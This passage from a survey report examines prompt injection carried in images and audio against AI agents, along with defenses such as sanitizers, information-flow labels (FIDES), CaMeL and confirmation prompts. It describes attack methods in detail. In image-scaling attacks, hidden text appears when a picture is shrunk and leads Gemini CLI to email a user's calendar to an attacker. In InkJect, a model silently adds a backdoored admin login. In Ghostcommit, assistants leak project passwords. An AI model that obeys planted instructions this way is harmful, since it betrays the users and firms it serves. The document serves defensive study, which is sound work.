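The models often did not follow commands that they could read. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could copy out and identify more than 90% of the marker and format commands in page images, but it carried out only 38% of the marker commands and 58% of the format commands. This supports Zhang and colleagues' view that models give less authority to words in a picture.

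Legibility also affected how often Qwen followed the replacement command. Enlarging the type or raising the resolution each increased the rate by over 25 percentage points. Small, coarse pages therefore offer some defense, but they also lowered the quality of Qwen's honest answers. Even at the normal settings, Qwen's score on questions that required combining two passages fell from 59.2 to 36.7 out of 100 when it worked from images. Claude Haiku 5.5's score on the same questions did not fall.

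### Why the attack and the defense can both work

Zhang and colleagues tested pictures as protection, comparing two ways of delivering hostile content, and found that it usually succeeds less often as a picture. Chen and colleagues attacked strong models that received an image from the start, and found that an attacker who can keep refining a sentence often succeeds. These findings are compatible because pictures can make attacks harder without preventing them.

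Both groups also suspect that models tend to treat words in images as content rather than instructions. Chen and colleagues say this may explain why earlier attacks through images did so poorly on commercial models. The pattern does not always hold, since an image in their own simulated chat channel enabled attacks that had failed as text alone.

The two studies' percentages are not comparable. Claude Opus 4.7 followed the attacker's instructions in 47% of cases in one study and 11.9% in the other, but the studies differed in their tasks, their tools, how they searched for attacks, and where the image entered the conversation.

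For the accounts agent, the defense's usefulness depends on whether a stranger's words arrive as text or as an image. The body of an email is text, so the firm could render it as an image and might benefit, depending on its model. The scanned invoice is already an image, and Zhang and colleagues state that their defense offers no protection against image-based attacks. If the firm converts the scan to plain text for convenience, it may lose whatever resistance the image provided.

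### Sanitizers made of several agents

Syed, Abdel Moaty and Almutairi (2025), in *Toward Trustworthy Agentic AI*, propose combining these checks in a system where separate agents clean the text and the images before the main model receives them. The image agent reads any words with OCR, examines the metadata, looks for anomalies and gives each patch of the image a trust score. It blurs or blacks out patches with low scores. Another agent checks the main model's answer before it reaches other agents or tools. A shared ledger records where each piece of content came from and the level of trust the system assigns to it.

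In the researchers' own test, this system detected 94% of injections, compared with 52% for a keyword filter and 66% for a model with extra safety training. Syed and colleagues list "Multimodal Provable Safety" among its properties, on the grounds that all content passes through the sanitizers. A designer can guarantee this routing, but it doesn't ensure that the sanitizers catch every attack, and the system missed about 6% of injections in the test.

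The design also uses a mask that reduces the main model's attention to content with a low trust score. An experiment by Liu, Xu and colleagues casts doubt on this step for images. They prevented Qwen3-VL-8B from attending to the positions in its input that held a planted command. This stopped the attack completely when the command was in text, but with page images the success rate for format commands fell only from 79% to 76%, because the vision encoder had already spread the command's meaning to other parts of the page. Blocking the whole page stopped the attack, but would also hide a legitimate invoice. A sanitizer that blacks out the suspicious words before the encoder processes the image, as in the robot tests, avoids this problem.

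### What developers report about their own models

Developers report that their newer models resist prompt injection better. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 on July 24. The Decoder, citing the card, reports that attacks on browser agents failed in all 129 test scenarios. On a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

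Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. Real attackers can also choose the attacks that work best.

In earlier results from Anthropic, reported by VentureBeat, the success of attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 depended heavily on the setting and the number of attempts. Attacks never succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 20 attempts would have succeeded about 98% of the time, so some test cases must have been much harder to break than others.

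None of these figures measures instructions in pictures or speech separately from instructions in typed text. The graphical-interface result probably comes closest, since agents that use graphical interfaces usually work from screenshots. For scanned invoices and voice messages, the best available measurements still come from outside researchers, who mostly tested models that now have successors.

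## Demonstrations on deployed products and attacks seen in use

Most of the laboratory tests used bare models or agents built for the purpose. In August 2025, the security firm Trail of Bits attacked products already in use, with an attack that used the products' own image preparation.

### Text that appears when a picture shrinks

Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* describes an attack on Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant for programmers. The researchers had connected it to Zapier, a service that lets one program act in others, such as a calendar or a mailbox. When a user gave the assistant a harmless-looking picture, software shrank it before the model received it, and an instruction invisible at full size became legible. The model followed the instruction and used Zapier to send the user's Google Calendar data to the attacker's email address.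 Gemini CLI showed no preview, so the user never saw the smaller version.

The researchers also got image-scaling attacks to work on five other targets:

- Vertex AI Studio, Google's site for developers, with a Gemini model behind it
- the Gemini website
- Gemini's programming interface, reached through a separate command-line program
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI agent from another company

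Trail of Bits believes many more products are affected. Vertex AI Studio was particularly misleading because it showed users the full-size image while the model received a smaller version.

Aliasing causes this. A picture made of alternating black and white columns, each one pixel wide, looks grey from a distance. A program that halves the width by keeping every second column will produce solid black or solid white, depending on where it starts, and neither was visible in the original. A repeating pattern can only be recovered from more than two samples per repeat, and this program takes one.

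Better scaling methods combine several pixels, but often too few. If a program shrinks a picture tenfold in each direction, every new pixel replaces 100 old ones. Of the three common methods that Trail of Bits examined, the simplest uses one of those 100, the next uses four, and the most elaborate uses 16. Unless the program smooths the picture first, the other pixels don't affect what the model receives, though they make up most of what a person sees.

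Large images therefore give an attacker more room to hide changes. When the service for an older Claude model shrinks the scanned invoice, even a method that keeps individual pixels would use 74% of the invoice's pixels. The same method would use only about 10% of the pixels in a 12-megapixel phone photo reduced to the same area.

### Google's reply

According to the podcast Daily Security Review, Google argued that the attack requires non-default settings, such as automatic approval of tool calls. Trail of Bits says it used the default configuration of the Zapier connection, which turns on automatic approval in Gemini CLI. Both can be right, since the two defaults belong to different products. A cautious default offers little protection if a popular add-on changes it during installation, and the person who installs the add-on may not realize that the assistant no longer asks for approval.

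Google's argument is about approval, which determines how much harm an injected instruction can do. Google doesn't dispute that the model received text the user could not see. There seems to be no published retest of the six products, so it is unclear whether such pictures still work on current versions.

### What researchers knew by 2020

The weakness was not new. *Decamouflage* (2020) credits the image-scaling attack to Xiao and colleagues, who described it in 2019 as a threat to image classifiers. Those models took pictures of one small fixed size, so almost every picture had to shrink first. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) defines a successful attack by two conditions. If S is an innocent picture, T is the picture the attacker wants the model to receive, and A is the file the attacker sends, then

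A ≈ S, and scale(A) ≈ T.

Unlike an adversarial perturbation, an image-scaling attack has to match the program that scales the image rather than the model. Trail of Bits had to work out how each product shrank images before the attacks succeeded.

In 2020, Quiring and colleagues at TU Braunschweig analyzed the cause of image-scaling attacks and proposed two ways to prevent them. One is to use a scaling method that gives every original pixel a fair share in the result. The other keeps the existing method but first uses neighboring pixels to rebuild the ones it will read. *Decamouflage* says the first does not fit existing scaling programs and the second lowers picture quality, which would matter for an invoice's small print. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) nevertheless calls these defenses provably effective.

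Trail of Bits is less hopeful and advises against relying on a safer scaling method, partly because such attacks are not limited to the three methods it studied. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a proof about one scaling method is useful to a firm that controls all the scaling, which a firm that sends pictures to a commercial model usually doesn't. The same method can also behave differently in different software libraries.

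Other researchers have tried to detect these pictures. One early test shrinks the picture, enlarges it again and compares the result with the original, since an ordinary picture should look roughly the same. Another compares the distribution of brightness before and after shrinking. Unlike prevention, detection can reveal who has been sending such files.

These tests grew out of attacks on classifiers, where the attacker often replaced the whole picture. A planted sentence is much smaller. If it covers 1% of the page and changes each of those pixels by 100 grey levels, the average difference over the page is only one level, and shrinking a harmless page of small print could easily cause a larger difference. The 2023 study distinguishes changes to the whole picture from changes to one area, and a detector for invoices would need to work on the second kind.

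### Limiting the size and showing the result

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploads instead of shrinking pictures. If a product has to transform a picture, it should show the user the version that the model receives, including in command-line tools and APIs. The firm considers the strongest defense to be requiring the user's explicit confirmation before text in a picture can start a sensitive action. This also works against injections that don't involve scaling.

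The accounts agent could follow the first recommendation fairly closely. Its cleaner already decodes every invoice, so it can reject enormous pages and shrink the others below the model's size limit with a method that averages all the pixels. The model's service would then not need to shrink the page again. This moves the risky step into a program the firm controls, which helps only if the firm chose that program's scaling method carefully.

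A preview is less useful here because the agent handles incoming invoices unattended, but it helps later, when the bookkeeper approves the payment. The approval screen should show the same small image that the model received, next to the payee and the account number.

### Three readers, three versions

Format normalization is supposed to remove unexpected content from a file. In the scaling attack, resizing the image introduced suspicious text instead, and the attack worked because the person, the scanner and the model did not all receive the same version. A scanner that searched the full-size image would have correctly found no suspicious text in it.

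Size is only one way for the versions to differ. The table lists other features that a cleaner's designers should check.

| Feature | How the versions can differ | What the cleaner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | A viewer blends the picture with a background, while another program ignores transparency and uses the stored colors | Blend it onto a fixed white background, then drop the transparency data |
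| Animation | A person watches the frames play, while the model may get only one | Keep one frame and discard the others |
| Rotation tag | A viewer turns the picture upright, while another program ignores the tag | Rotate the pixels, then delete the tag |
| Stereo sound | A person hears two channels, while the model may get a single mixed one | Mix to one channel and keep only that version |

Transparency is the easiest of these to get wrong. A fully transparent black pixel looks white on a white page, but a program that discards the transparency value treats it as black. The same image can also look different in two image viewers if one has a white background and the other a dark one.

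Claude receives only the first frame of an animation, so a person who looks at the file a few seconds after it starts playing may see a different frame. Google's service merges a recording's channels by averaging them, so samples of 0.5 on the left and −0.5 on the right become zero. A sound that a person hears clearly through headphones can therefore be missing from the audio the model receives, which makes the other sounds in the recording relatively louder.

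These problems can occur even when no decoder is flawed and every program follows its specification. The remedy is for the cleaner to make all such changes once, at the start. The injection filter, the model, the bookkeeper's screen and the archive copy kept for investigations then all use the file it produced. If any later program resizes, flattens or mixes the file again, the filter's result no longer applies to what the model receives. The original can still be quarantined, as long as no one mistakes it for the picture the agent acted on.

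### InkJect and text too pale to notice

People, OCR programs and AI models can read different words in the same image. In July 2026 the security firm DeepKeep announced an attack it calls InkJect, which comes in two forms. In one, the instruction is white or nearly white text on a white background. In the other, the text is distorted so that an OCR program can't read it. The model could still read the text in both cases.

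*Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) describes one of the tests, in which a developer asked a model to add a simple information page to a website and referred it to a public code repository. An image in the repository contained a hidden instruction. The model added the page but also, without notifying the developer, added a login system with an administrator account whose details the attacker knew.

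DeepKeep tested two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and two from OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.2. Antipov (2026), in the Russian-language article *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ*, reports that all four followed the instructions in both forms. Davison adds that success rates varied between the models but gives no figures. A model could therefore be counted as having followed the instructions whether it did so once in 50 attempts or every time.

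The company told OpenAI and Anthropic about the attack. Neither article mentions a reply, so it is unclear whether either developer considered it a flaw to fix or an example of a problem it already knew about.

DeepKeep's chief technology officer, Yossi Altevet, says the models would have refused the same attack as typed text. The Pictionary tests found the opposite tendency, although adding an image also made attacks more successful on Chen and colleagues' simulated OpenClaw agent. One possible explanation is that a well-trained model refuses familiar typed attacks but has had less training on the same words in an image. Pictures could then look safer than text on average, even though some commands work only as pictures. DeepKeep's announcement can't settle this because it doesn't give success rates for both versions.

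The two forms pose different problems for a sanitizer. Pale text is present in the pixel values, so simple arithmetic can deal with it. If the background has a value of 255 and the letters 250, reducing the image to eight levels per color channel gives both the same value, which erases the letters. To detect the text instead of erasing it, a defender can increase the contrast before running OCR. Both steps have gaps, because slightly darker letters may survive the rounding, and a legitimate invoice may contain pale grey terms that the firm needs.

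Distorted text survives either step. It is dark and large enough for a person to see, and only the OCR program fails to read it. A filter that relies on OCR alone will miss it, however well it classifies the words it receives. The firm could instead use a vision model as the scanner, whose reading of the page would be much closer to the agent's. The scanner would then be exposed to the same instruction as the agent, so it should have no tools and no access to the mailbox.

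### A picture that only the agent opened

Also in July 2026, the ASSET Research Group at the University of Missouri–Kansas City published Ghostcommit, an attack on coding assistants. It worked because the people and programs that might have flagged the image never checked it, so nothing in the image had to be pale or distorted.

Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) describes an attack that begins with a pull request, a proposal to change a software project. The pull request contains a PNG image with the malicious instruction and a text file of the kind that coding assistants read for a project's rules. The text file looks harmless and refers to the image. Once the project accepts the change, the attack runs when a developer asks an assistant for some routine work. The assistant reads the rules, opens the image, and copies the project's passwords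 into the source code in disguised form. If the developer publishes the code, the attacker can recover the passwords.

Antipov's *Загрузил PNG с котиком, потерял все пароли проекта* (2026) also reports that two automated reviewers, CodeRabbit and Bugbot, raised no objection to the pull request. CodeRabbit skips images by default, so it missed even a test image openly labeled as a malicious injection. In one trial, the coding tool Cursor, running a Claude Sonnet model, copied the password file accurately enough for the researchers to restore it exactly. Programs that search code for leaked passwords did not recognize the disguised copy.

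The coding tool mattered more than the model. Cursor and Google's Antigravity leaked the passwords with models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic's Claude Code refused with every model the researchers tried, including the Sonnet model that had leaked them elsewhere. In one run, an Opus model wrote out the secret, then detected the trick and deleted the secret. Malwarebytes points out that the tool controls which files to load, which project rules to trust and which safeguards to apply.

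This evidence is useful for comparing agents because it comes from testing the same model with different software around it. It would be more useful with the number of trials for each combination, since a refusal in every trial could mean five trials or 500. The tools also change often.

The researchers notified the makers of the affected tools before publishing. Antipov does not report any replies.

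They also looked at whether such a pull request would get past human reviewers. In 6,480 pull requests to 300 active open-source projects, 73% of the accepted changes had received no substantial review by a person or a program. Reviewers might look harder at a stranger's first contribution than at these ordinary changes, but the figure makes the first stage of the attack plausible.

As a remedy, the group built a reviewer that examines images as well as text. On 80 pull requests it had not seen before, it caught every attack that used an image, missed one other attack, and raised no false alarms on the 30 harmless changes. With only 30 harmless examples, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 10%. The group also created the test attacks itself, so the result does not show how well the reviewer would work against someone trying to evade it.

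For the accounts mailbox, this means listing every file the agent can open and checking that something else opens it first. An email filter that reads the message and the PDF but skips the PNG logo in the signature leaves the same gap. Malwarebytes advises inspecting attachments that aren't text, restricting access to secrets, and watching for agents that read password files without an obvious reason. The last two measures would have limited the damage in the Ghostcommit tests even if every reviewer had missed the image.

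### What attackers have actually used

Trail of Bits, DeepKeep and the ASSET group all attacked systems to show that such attacks were possible. Criminals may prefer other methods, especially if easier methods still work.

Attackers put comments in malicious code to tell AI scanners that the code is safe. Cloudflare, a company that protects and delivers websites, examines these comments in its *Threat report* (April 2026). One example repeats the claim in several languages, including Latvian. Cloudflare first tested such comments in short pieces of code, about 1,500 words long. For most models below the top rank, exaggerated claims of safety made the scanner more likely to treat the code as malicious. Cloudflare cautions that this early test did not show what happens when the code is longer or contains many such comments, which attackers sometimes scatter through a file.

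All of this was text. The attackers also had a narrower aim than Trail of Bits, since they wanted a scanner to overlook something and did not need an agent to act.

Agents are most likely to meet planted instructions in web pages and phishing emails. Researchers can count text injections there by searching millions of pages or messages for suspicious phrases. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for images or recordings, so it is not known how often real attackers use them against agents. The known examples of instructions planted in images come almost entirely from researchers. For audio, the closest thing to a product demonstration is the AudioHijack test on commercial voice agents, also run by researchers.

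Criminals and spyware makers have exploited the structure of image files, using both decoder flaws and polyglots. A firm deciding what to fix first therefore has much better evidence for updating and isolating its decoders than for any filter against hidden text in pictures.

There are reasons to think that image-borne injection really is rare. Text is easy to write and works on any agent that reads it, while an image-scaling attack has to match one product's software. Attackers will probably not bother with images as long as text instructions work. If developers get better at stopping those, attackers will have more reason to use images.

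The absence of reports is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because few people are looking. To find a planted sentence in a picture, an investigator has to download the picture, reproduce the target product's scaling, and read the result with something more capable than ordinary OCR. A reviewer that skips images by default, as CodeRabbit did, would never report one. Victims may not notice either, since the developer in DeepKeep's test got the web page they had asked for.

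A firm can collect some evidence of its own by having its sanitizer save the exact images the model receives, then checking a random sample for instructions. Finding none in 3,000 invoices would suggest, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one in 1,000 contains an instruction the checker can recognize. That result is little help in predicting whether a determined thief will send a malicious invoice next month, which is why Trail of Bits relies mainly on confirming sensitive actions.

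## Tests of systems built to withstand a deceived model

A confirmation prompt can stop a harmful action even after an injection has deceived the model. Some designs go further and limit what the model's output can do, since an attacker may control it, which is also how Chromium treats an image decoder.

### A model that reads but cannot act

In 2023 Simon Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern. A planning model receives the user's request but no untrusted content, and chooses which tools to use. A quarantined model reads the untrusted content and has no tools. The agent's software stores the quarantined model's answers in variables, which the planner can pass on by name without receiving their contents.

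The accounts agent could process an invoice like this:

1. The bookkeeper asks the agent to handle today's invoices.
2. The software fetches the scan, stores it in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name.
3. The planner sends the variable to the quarantined model and asks for the amount and the due date.
4. The software accepts only a number and a date in reply, and stores them in two new variables.
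5. The planner passes these variables to the bookkeeping tools.

The quarantined model may well follow an instruction planted among the payment terms, but it can't start a payment, and neither field can hold a sentence that could mislead the planner. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) enforce the format with constrained decoding, which limits the model to tokens that fit.

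Formats can be ranked by how much information they can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, a choice from a list of 200 suppliers carries at most about 7.6 bits, and free text has no fixed limit. A firm's rules could therefore allow a yes-or-no answer, but not a paragraph of text, to influence a payment.

Capacity is a poor measure of harm, though. One bit can approve a false invoice, and a deceived model could return €9,400 for an invoice of €4,900, since both are valid numbers. Costa and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and give the example of an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary.

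The firm can limit the damage by taking account numbers only from its own supplier records and comparing each amount with the purchase order. It could still pay a false amount where there is no order, but only to a supplier it already knows.

### Labels that follow the data

Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built these ideas into a system called FIDES. Its software attaches two labels to each piece of data. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", and the confidentiality label lists who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, x and y, the result is trusted only if both are, and its permitted readers are those on both lists:

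readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

Suppose the bookkeeper and the owner may read the firm's bank balance, while the bookkeeper and a supplier may read an email. Only the bookkeeper may then read a reply that draws on both. The software would stop the agent from sending that reply to the supplier, whatever led the model to write it.

The software also checks integrity before a sensitive tool call. A payment might have these labels:

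| Part of the call | Source | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to prepare a payment | Bookkeeper's request | Trusted |
| Account number | Supplier records | Trusted |
| Amount | Quarantined model's reading of the scan | Untrusted |

A strict policy requires every part to be trusted, so the software would block this payment or ask a person to approve it. A looser policy could accept an untrusted amount as long as the decision and the account number were trusted. Costa and colleagues give a similar rule for messages, which allows untrusted text if the recipient is trusted. If the planner opens the invoice itself, everything it decides afterward counts as untrusted.

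Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework in May 2026 as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) works through an example in which an instruction planted in a public bug report causes an agent to open a private file. FIDES allows the agent to open the file but labels its contents private, then blocks the agent from posting them in a public comment, so the contents stay inside the system even though the model was deceived.

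This depends on correct labels. In the current release, data from an unlabeled tool counts as trusted and public. If the firm added an OCR program and forgot to label it, a stranger's words would enter the system as trusted data. Microsoft's *Information flow control* extends the approach to prototypes based on GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant, and the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools.

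Labels also miss some indirect leaks. If the agent emails a supplier only when the bank balance is high enough, the supplier can learn something about the balance from whether an email arrives. Costa and colleagues accept this limit because preventing all such leaks would block too many useful actions.

### Plans written before the agent opens the mail

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, also separates a planner from a quarantined model. The planner writes a complete program before the agent reads anything untrusted, and an interpreter then runs it. For the invoice, the program could be:

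1. Get the supplier's name, the order number and the amount from the quarantined model.
2. Look up the order in the bookkeeping system.
3. If the amounts match, prepare a payment to the account on file.
4. If they don't, put the invoice in the bookkeeper's queue.

An instruction on the invoice can't add a step that forwards the mailbox to a stranger, but it can change the values the quarantined model returns and so determine whether the program runs step 3 or step 4. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. CaMeL can also track where data came from and apply policies to tool calls, which may catch some false values.

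CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read records from a database, a second summarized them, and a third sent the summary to a colleague. The second agent put the summary into its request to the third, which treated the whole request as trusted. An instruction planted in the database therefore became part of the third agent's plan, and that agent also sent the records to an outsider.

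The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately, much as parameterized queries do for databases. An accounts system with one agent reading invoices and another paying them would need the same separation. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL inherits a flaw from CaMeL's interpreter, which can wrongly leave a result labeled as trusted when an untrusted value determines which branch runs.

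### Results on text

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks and against a standard injection attack. They counted successful injections under attack and measured the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Design | Successful injections | Office tasks | Travel | Banking | Slack messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
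| Labels and policies, nothing hidden from the planner | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding content from the planner did not stop every attack, because the planner could choose to open a variable. The policy checks stopped the rest. The test used a fixed attack, which matters less here than in a test of a filter, because the checks depend on where data came from, not on how an attacker words it.

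In banking, FIDES completed barely half the tasks, partly because many of them ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES is supposed to block that, since an injection works the same way. Using a stronger model, o1, raised completion of travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

The researchers left constrained outputs out of this test because most AgentDojo tasks did not need them. The results therefore don't measure how well the accounts agent would work with a quarantined model that returns only numbers and dates.

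Peters-Gill and colleagues tested newer models on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, with 949 attack cases per model. The attack success rate averaged 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without either defense, so this test can't show whether the defenses would help that model against stronger attacks.

On 112 tasks in managing industrial equipment, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures occurred because the agent needed a step that the plan didn't include. In some cases, one agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the plan continued with the wrong data. An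 accounts agent could similarly use last month's order in place of the one requested.

Both studies used only text.

### Agents that work from screenshots

An agent that operates ordinary programs through the screen is harder to protect. A tool named "prepare payment" has a clear meaning, but a click might open a menu or send money, depending on what is under the pointer. These agents normally look at the screen after each action before choosing the next one.

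Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL by having the planner prepare for many possible screens in advance. At each stage, a quarantined vision model describes the screen, another quarantined call checks whether the description meets a condition such as "the login page is open", and the interpreter follows the matching branch. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches for AgentDojo.

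Tests of the design used OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in programs such as browsers and spreadsheets. Without isolation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 tasks within a 15-step limit. With isolation, it completed 31 of those 109 (28%) on the first attempt and 62 (57%) in at least one of five attempts.

The researchers emphasize the 57%, but reaching it requires someone to identify the successful attempt, and a firm can't safely try a payment five times. The 28% may be slightly too low, since Claude had completed all these tasks once and might have failed some on a second run even without isolation.

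Isolation reduced performance less for UI-TARS, a small open model. With isolation, the model completed 15.0% of all automatically scored tasks on the first attempt, compared with 17.7% without it. The improvement the researchers report for this model comes from giving the isolated version three attempts and the ordinary version one.

Isolation also used more computation. In a smaller test, the CaMeL version processed 1.9 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. A FIDES version processed 30 times as many because it sent the planner the full history at every step.

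#### Steering the agent with a false reading

The researchers then attacked their own design. Many websites show a cookie notice, so the plans usually included a step to dismiss one. A fake notice inside an advertisement led the vision model to return the wrong position to click, so the agent clicked through to the attacker's page. In another attack, an adversarial perturbation in an advertisement made the model choose the wrong link and give a plausible reason.

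Two extra checks were tested against the fake notices. Comparing the model's answer with the page's underlying structure caught 6 of 10 attacks but stopped 4 of 17 harmless tasks. Adding a second model to examine the screenshot caught 5 of 10 harder attacks and stopped 3 of 17 harmless tasks. The perturbation got past both checks. The samples are small, but they are enough to show that neither check is reliable.

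Foerster and colleagues expect a fraudulent transfer to be much harder, because the user's task must already include a transfer and the attacker must cause at least two consistent misreadings, for example of the recipient field and the confirmation button. The accounts agent would lose much of this protection if it copied account numbers from invoices. Its plan always includes a payment, and one misread number, or a false number printed on the invoice, would supply the recipient.

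None of these studies tested recordings. The firm could still apply the design to the voice message by limiting the quarantined model's output to a category, such as "payment query", and having someone call the supplier on the number in the firm's records. The firm would have to measure how many genuine requests this would misfile.

### Do these designs give up too much?

People use agents because agents can respond to what they find. A supplier might send a link to a portal instead of an attachment, or the bookkeeping program might show an unexpected dialog. An agent with a fixed plan fails if the planner did not foresee such events. The Frontier Model Forum notes that restricting an agent's scope can make it less useful, and the OSWorld results suggest that the loss is greatest for agents that act on what they see.

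Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), several of whom also designed FIDES, argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that the usual comparison with unprotected agents is unfair. In practice, many agents ask a person to approve every consequential action, but benchmarks let the unprotected agent act without asking. The researchers therefore measured TCR@k, the share of tasks an agent completes with at most k approvals.

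An ordinary agent running OpenAI's o3-mini had to ask before every consequential action, so it completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks when no approvals were allowed. FIDES completed 50.1%, and Prudentia, a new version of FIDES whose planner knows the security policies, completed 59.1%. With unlimited approvals, the ordinary agent needed an average total of 48.2 approvals for all the tasks it completed, compared with 18.8 for FIDES and about 17 for Prudentia.

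Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a document once instead of approving each action that follows from it. A trusted to-do list with ten items then requires one approval instead of ten. This is riskier for a scanned invoice, because if the bookkeeper endorsed a page with an instruction too pale to notice, the software would treat that instruction as trusted too.

The reply is convincing for a firm that would otherwise approve every payment by hand, but weaker for agents that work from screens. Kolluri and colleagues tested a browser agent, and Prudentia blocked every attack without any approvals, while attacks on the ordinary agent succeeded 15% to 61% of the time. But the agent received the page's text structure instead of screenshots, and its only tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post. It could do both without reading what other users had written, whereas an accounts agent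 has to read the invoice.

Foerster and colleagues argue that work on a screen is more predictable than it looks, and that success depends mainly on the planner. Better models should therefore reduce the loss without changes to the security design. Peters-Gill and colleagues found smaller losses with stronger models, which supports this for text. Foerster and colleagues used planners from 2025, so their results may understate what a current model could do from screenshots.

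### What a person's approval is worth

The number of approvals measures how often an agent interrupts people, but not whether they make good decisions. Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would stop any harmful action. They cite earlier research on confirmation fatigue, in which people who see too many security prompts start approving them without thinking, but did not measure it themselves. The Frontier Model Forum warns that prompts people click through may create only an illusion of oversight.

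Fewer approval prompts should help people check each one carefully. A firm with 10,000 invoices a year handles about 40 per working day. If 90% match an order and the agent can process those alone, four are left for the bookkeeper to check. That is few enough that the bookkeeper can reasonably compare each one with the scan and phone the supplier if something looks wrong.

The content of the prompts matters as much as their number. If a deceived model misreads €4,900 as €9,400, a prompt that shows only "Pay €9,400?" repeats the error. The bookkeeper needs to see the order and the picture that the model received. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of such prompts to future work, but suggest showing where each value came from. Microsoft describes the approvals in its release as coarse and has asked developers how it could better explain why a prompt appeared.

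### Google's layered defense

Google uses confirmation as one of several defenses in Gemini, its assistant for email, documents and calendars. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes the main layers:

- Google trains the model on examples of attacks.
- Classifiers look for malicious instructions in emails and files, and the system removes what they find or blocks the response.
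- Extra instructions around the content remind the model to stick to the user's task.
- The software refuses to load outside images in Gemini's answers and removes suspicious links, which closes two routes for sending data out.
- Gemini asks for confirmation before some risky actions, such as deleting calendar events.
- A notice tells the user when a defense has stopped an attack.

Gemini's training, classifiers and reminders make a successful injection less likely. The limits on images and links still work after the model has been deceived, and user confirmation can too if the user is paying attention. Unlike CaMeL, these defenses let the main model read and respond to a stranger's email, so Gemini keeps more of its flexibility but has no comparable guarantee.

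Google published no attack success rates with this description, so outsiders can't tell how much each layer contributes or how well the system handles instructions in pictures and recordings. The layers' failures probably aren't independent, because a planted sentence that reads like an ordinary payment term could get past both the classifier and the model's training. If they were independent, three layers that each missed 10% of attacks would together miss only 0.1%. Google wrote in a later post that indirect prompt injection is not the kind of technical problem "you 'solve' and move on."
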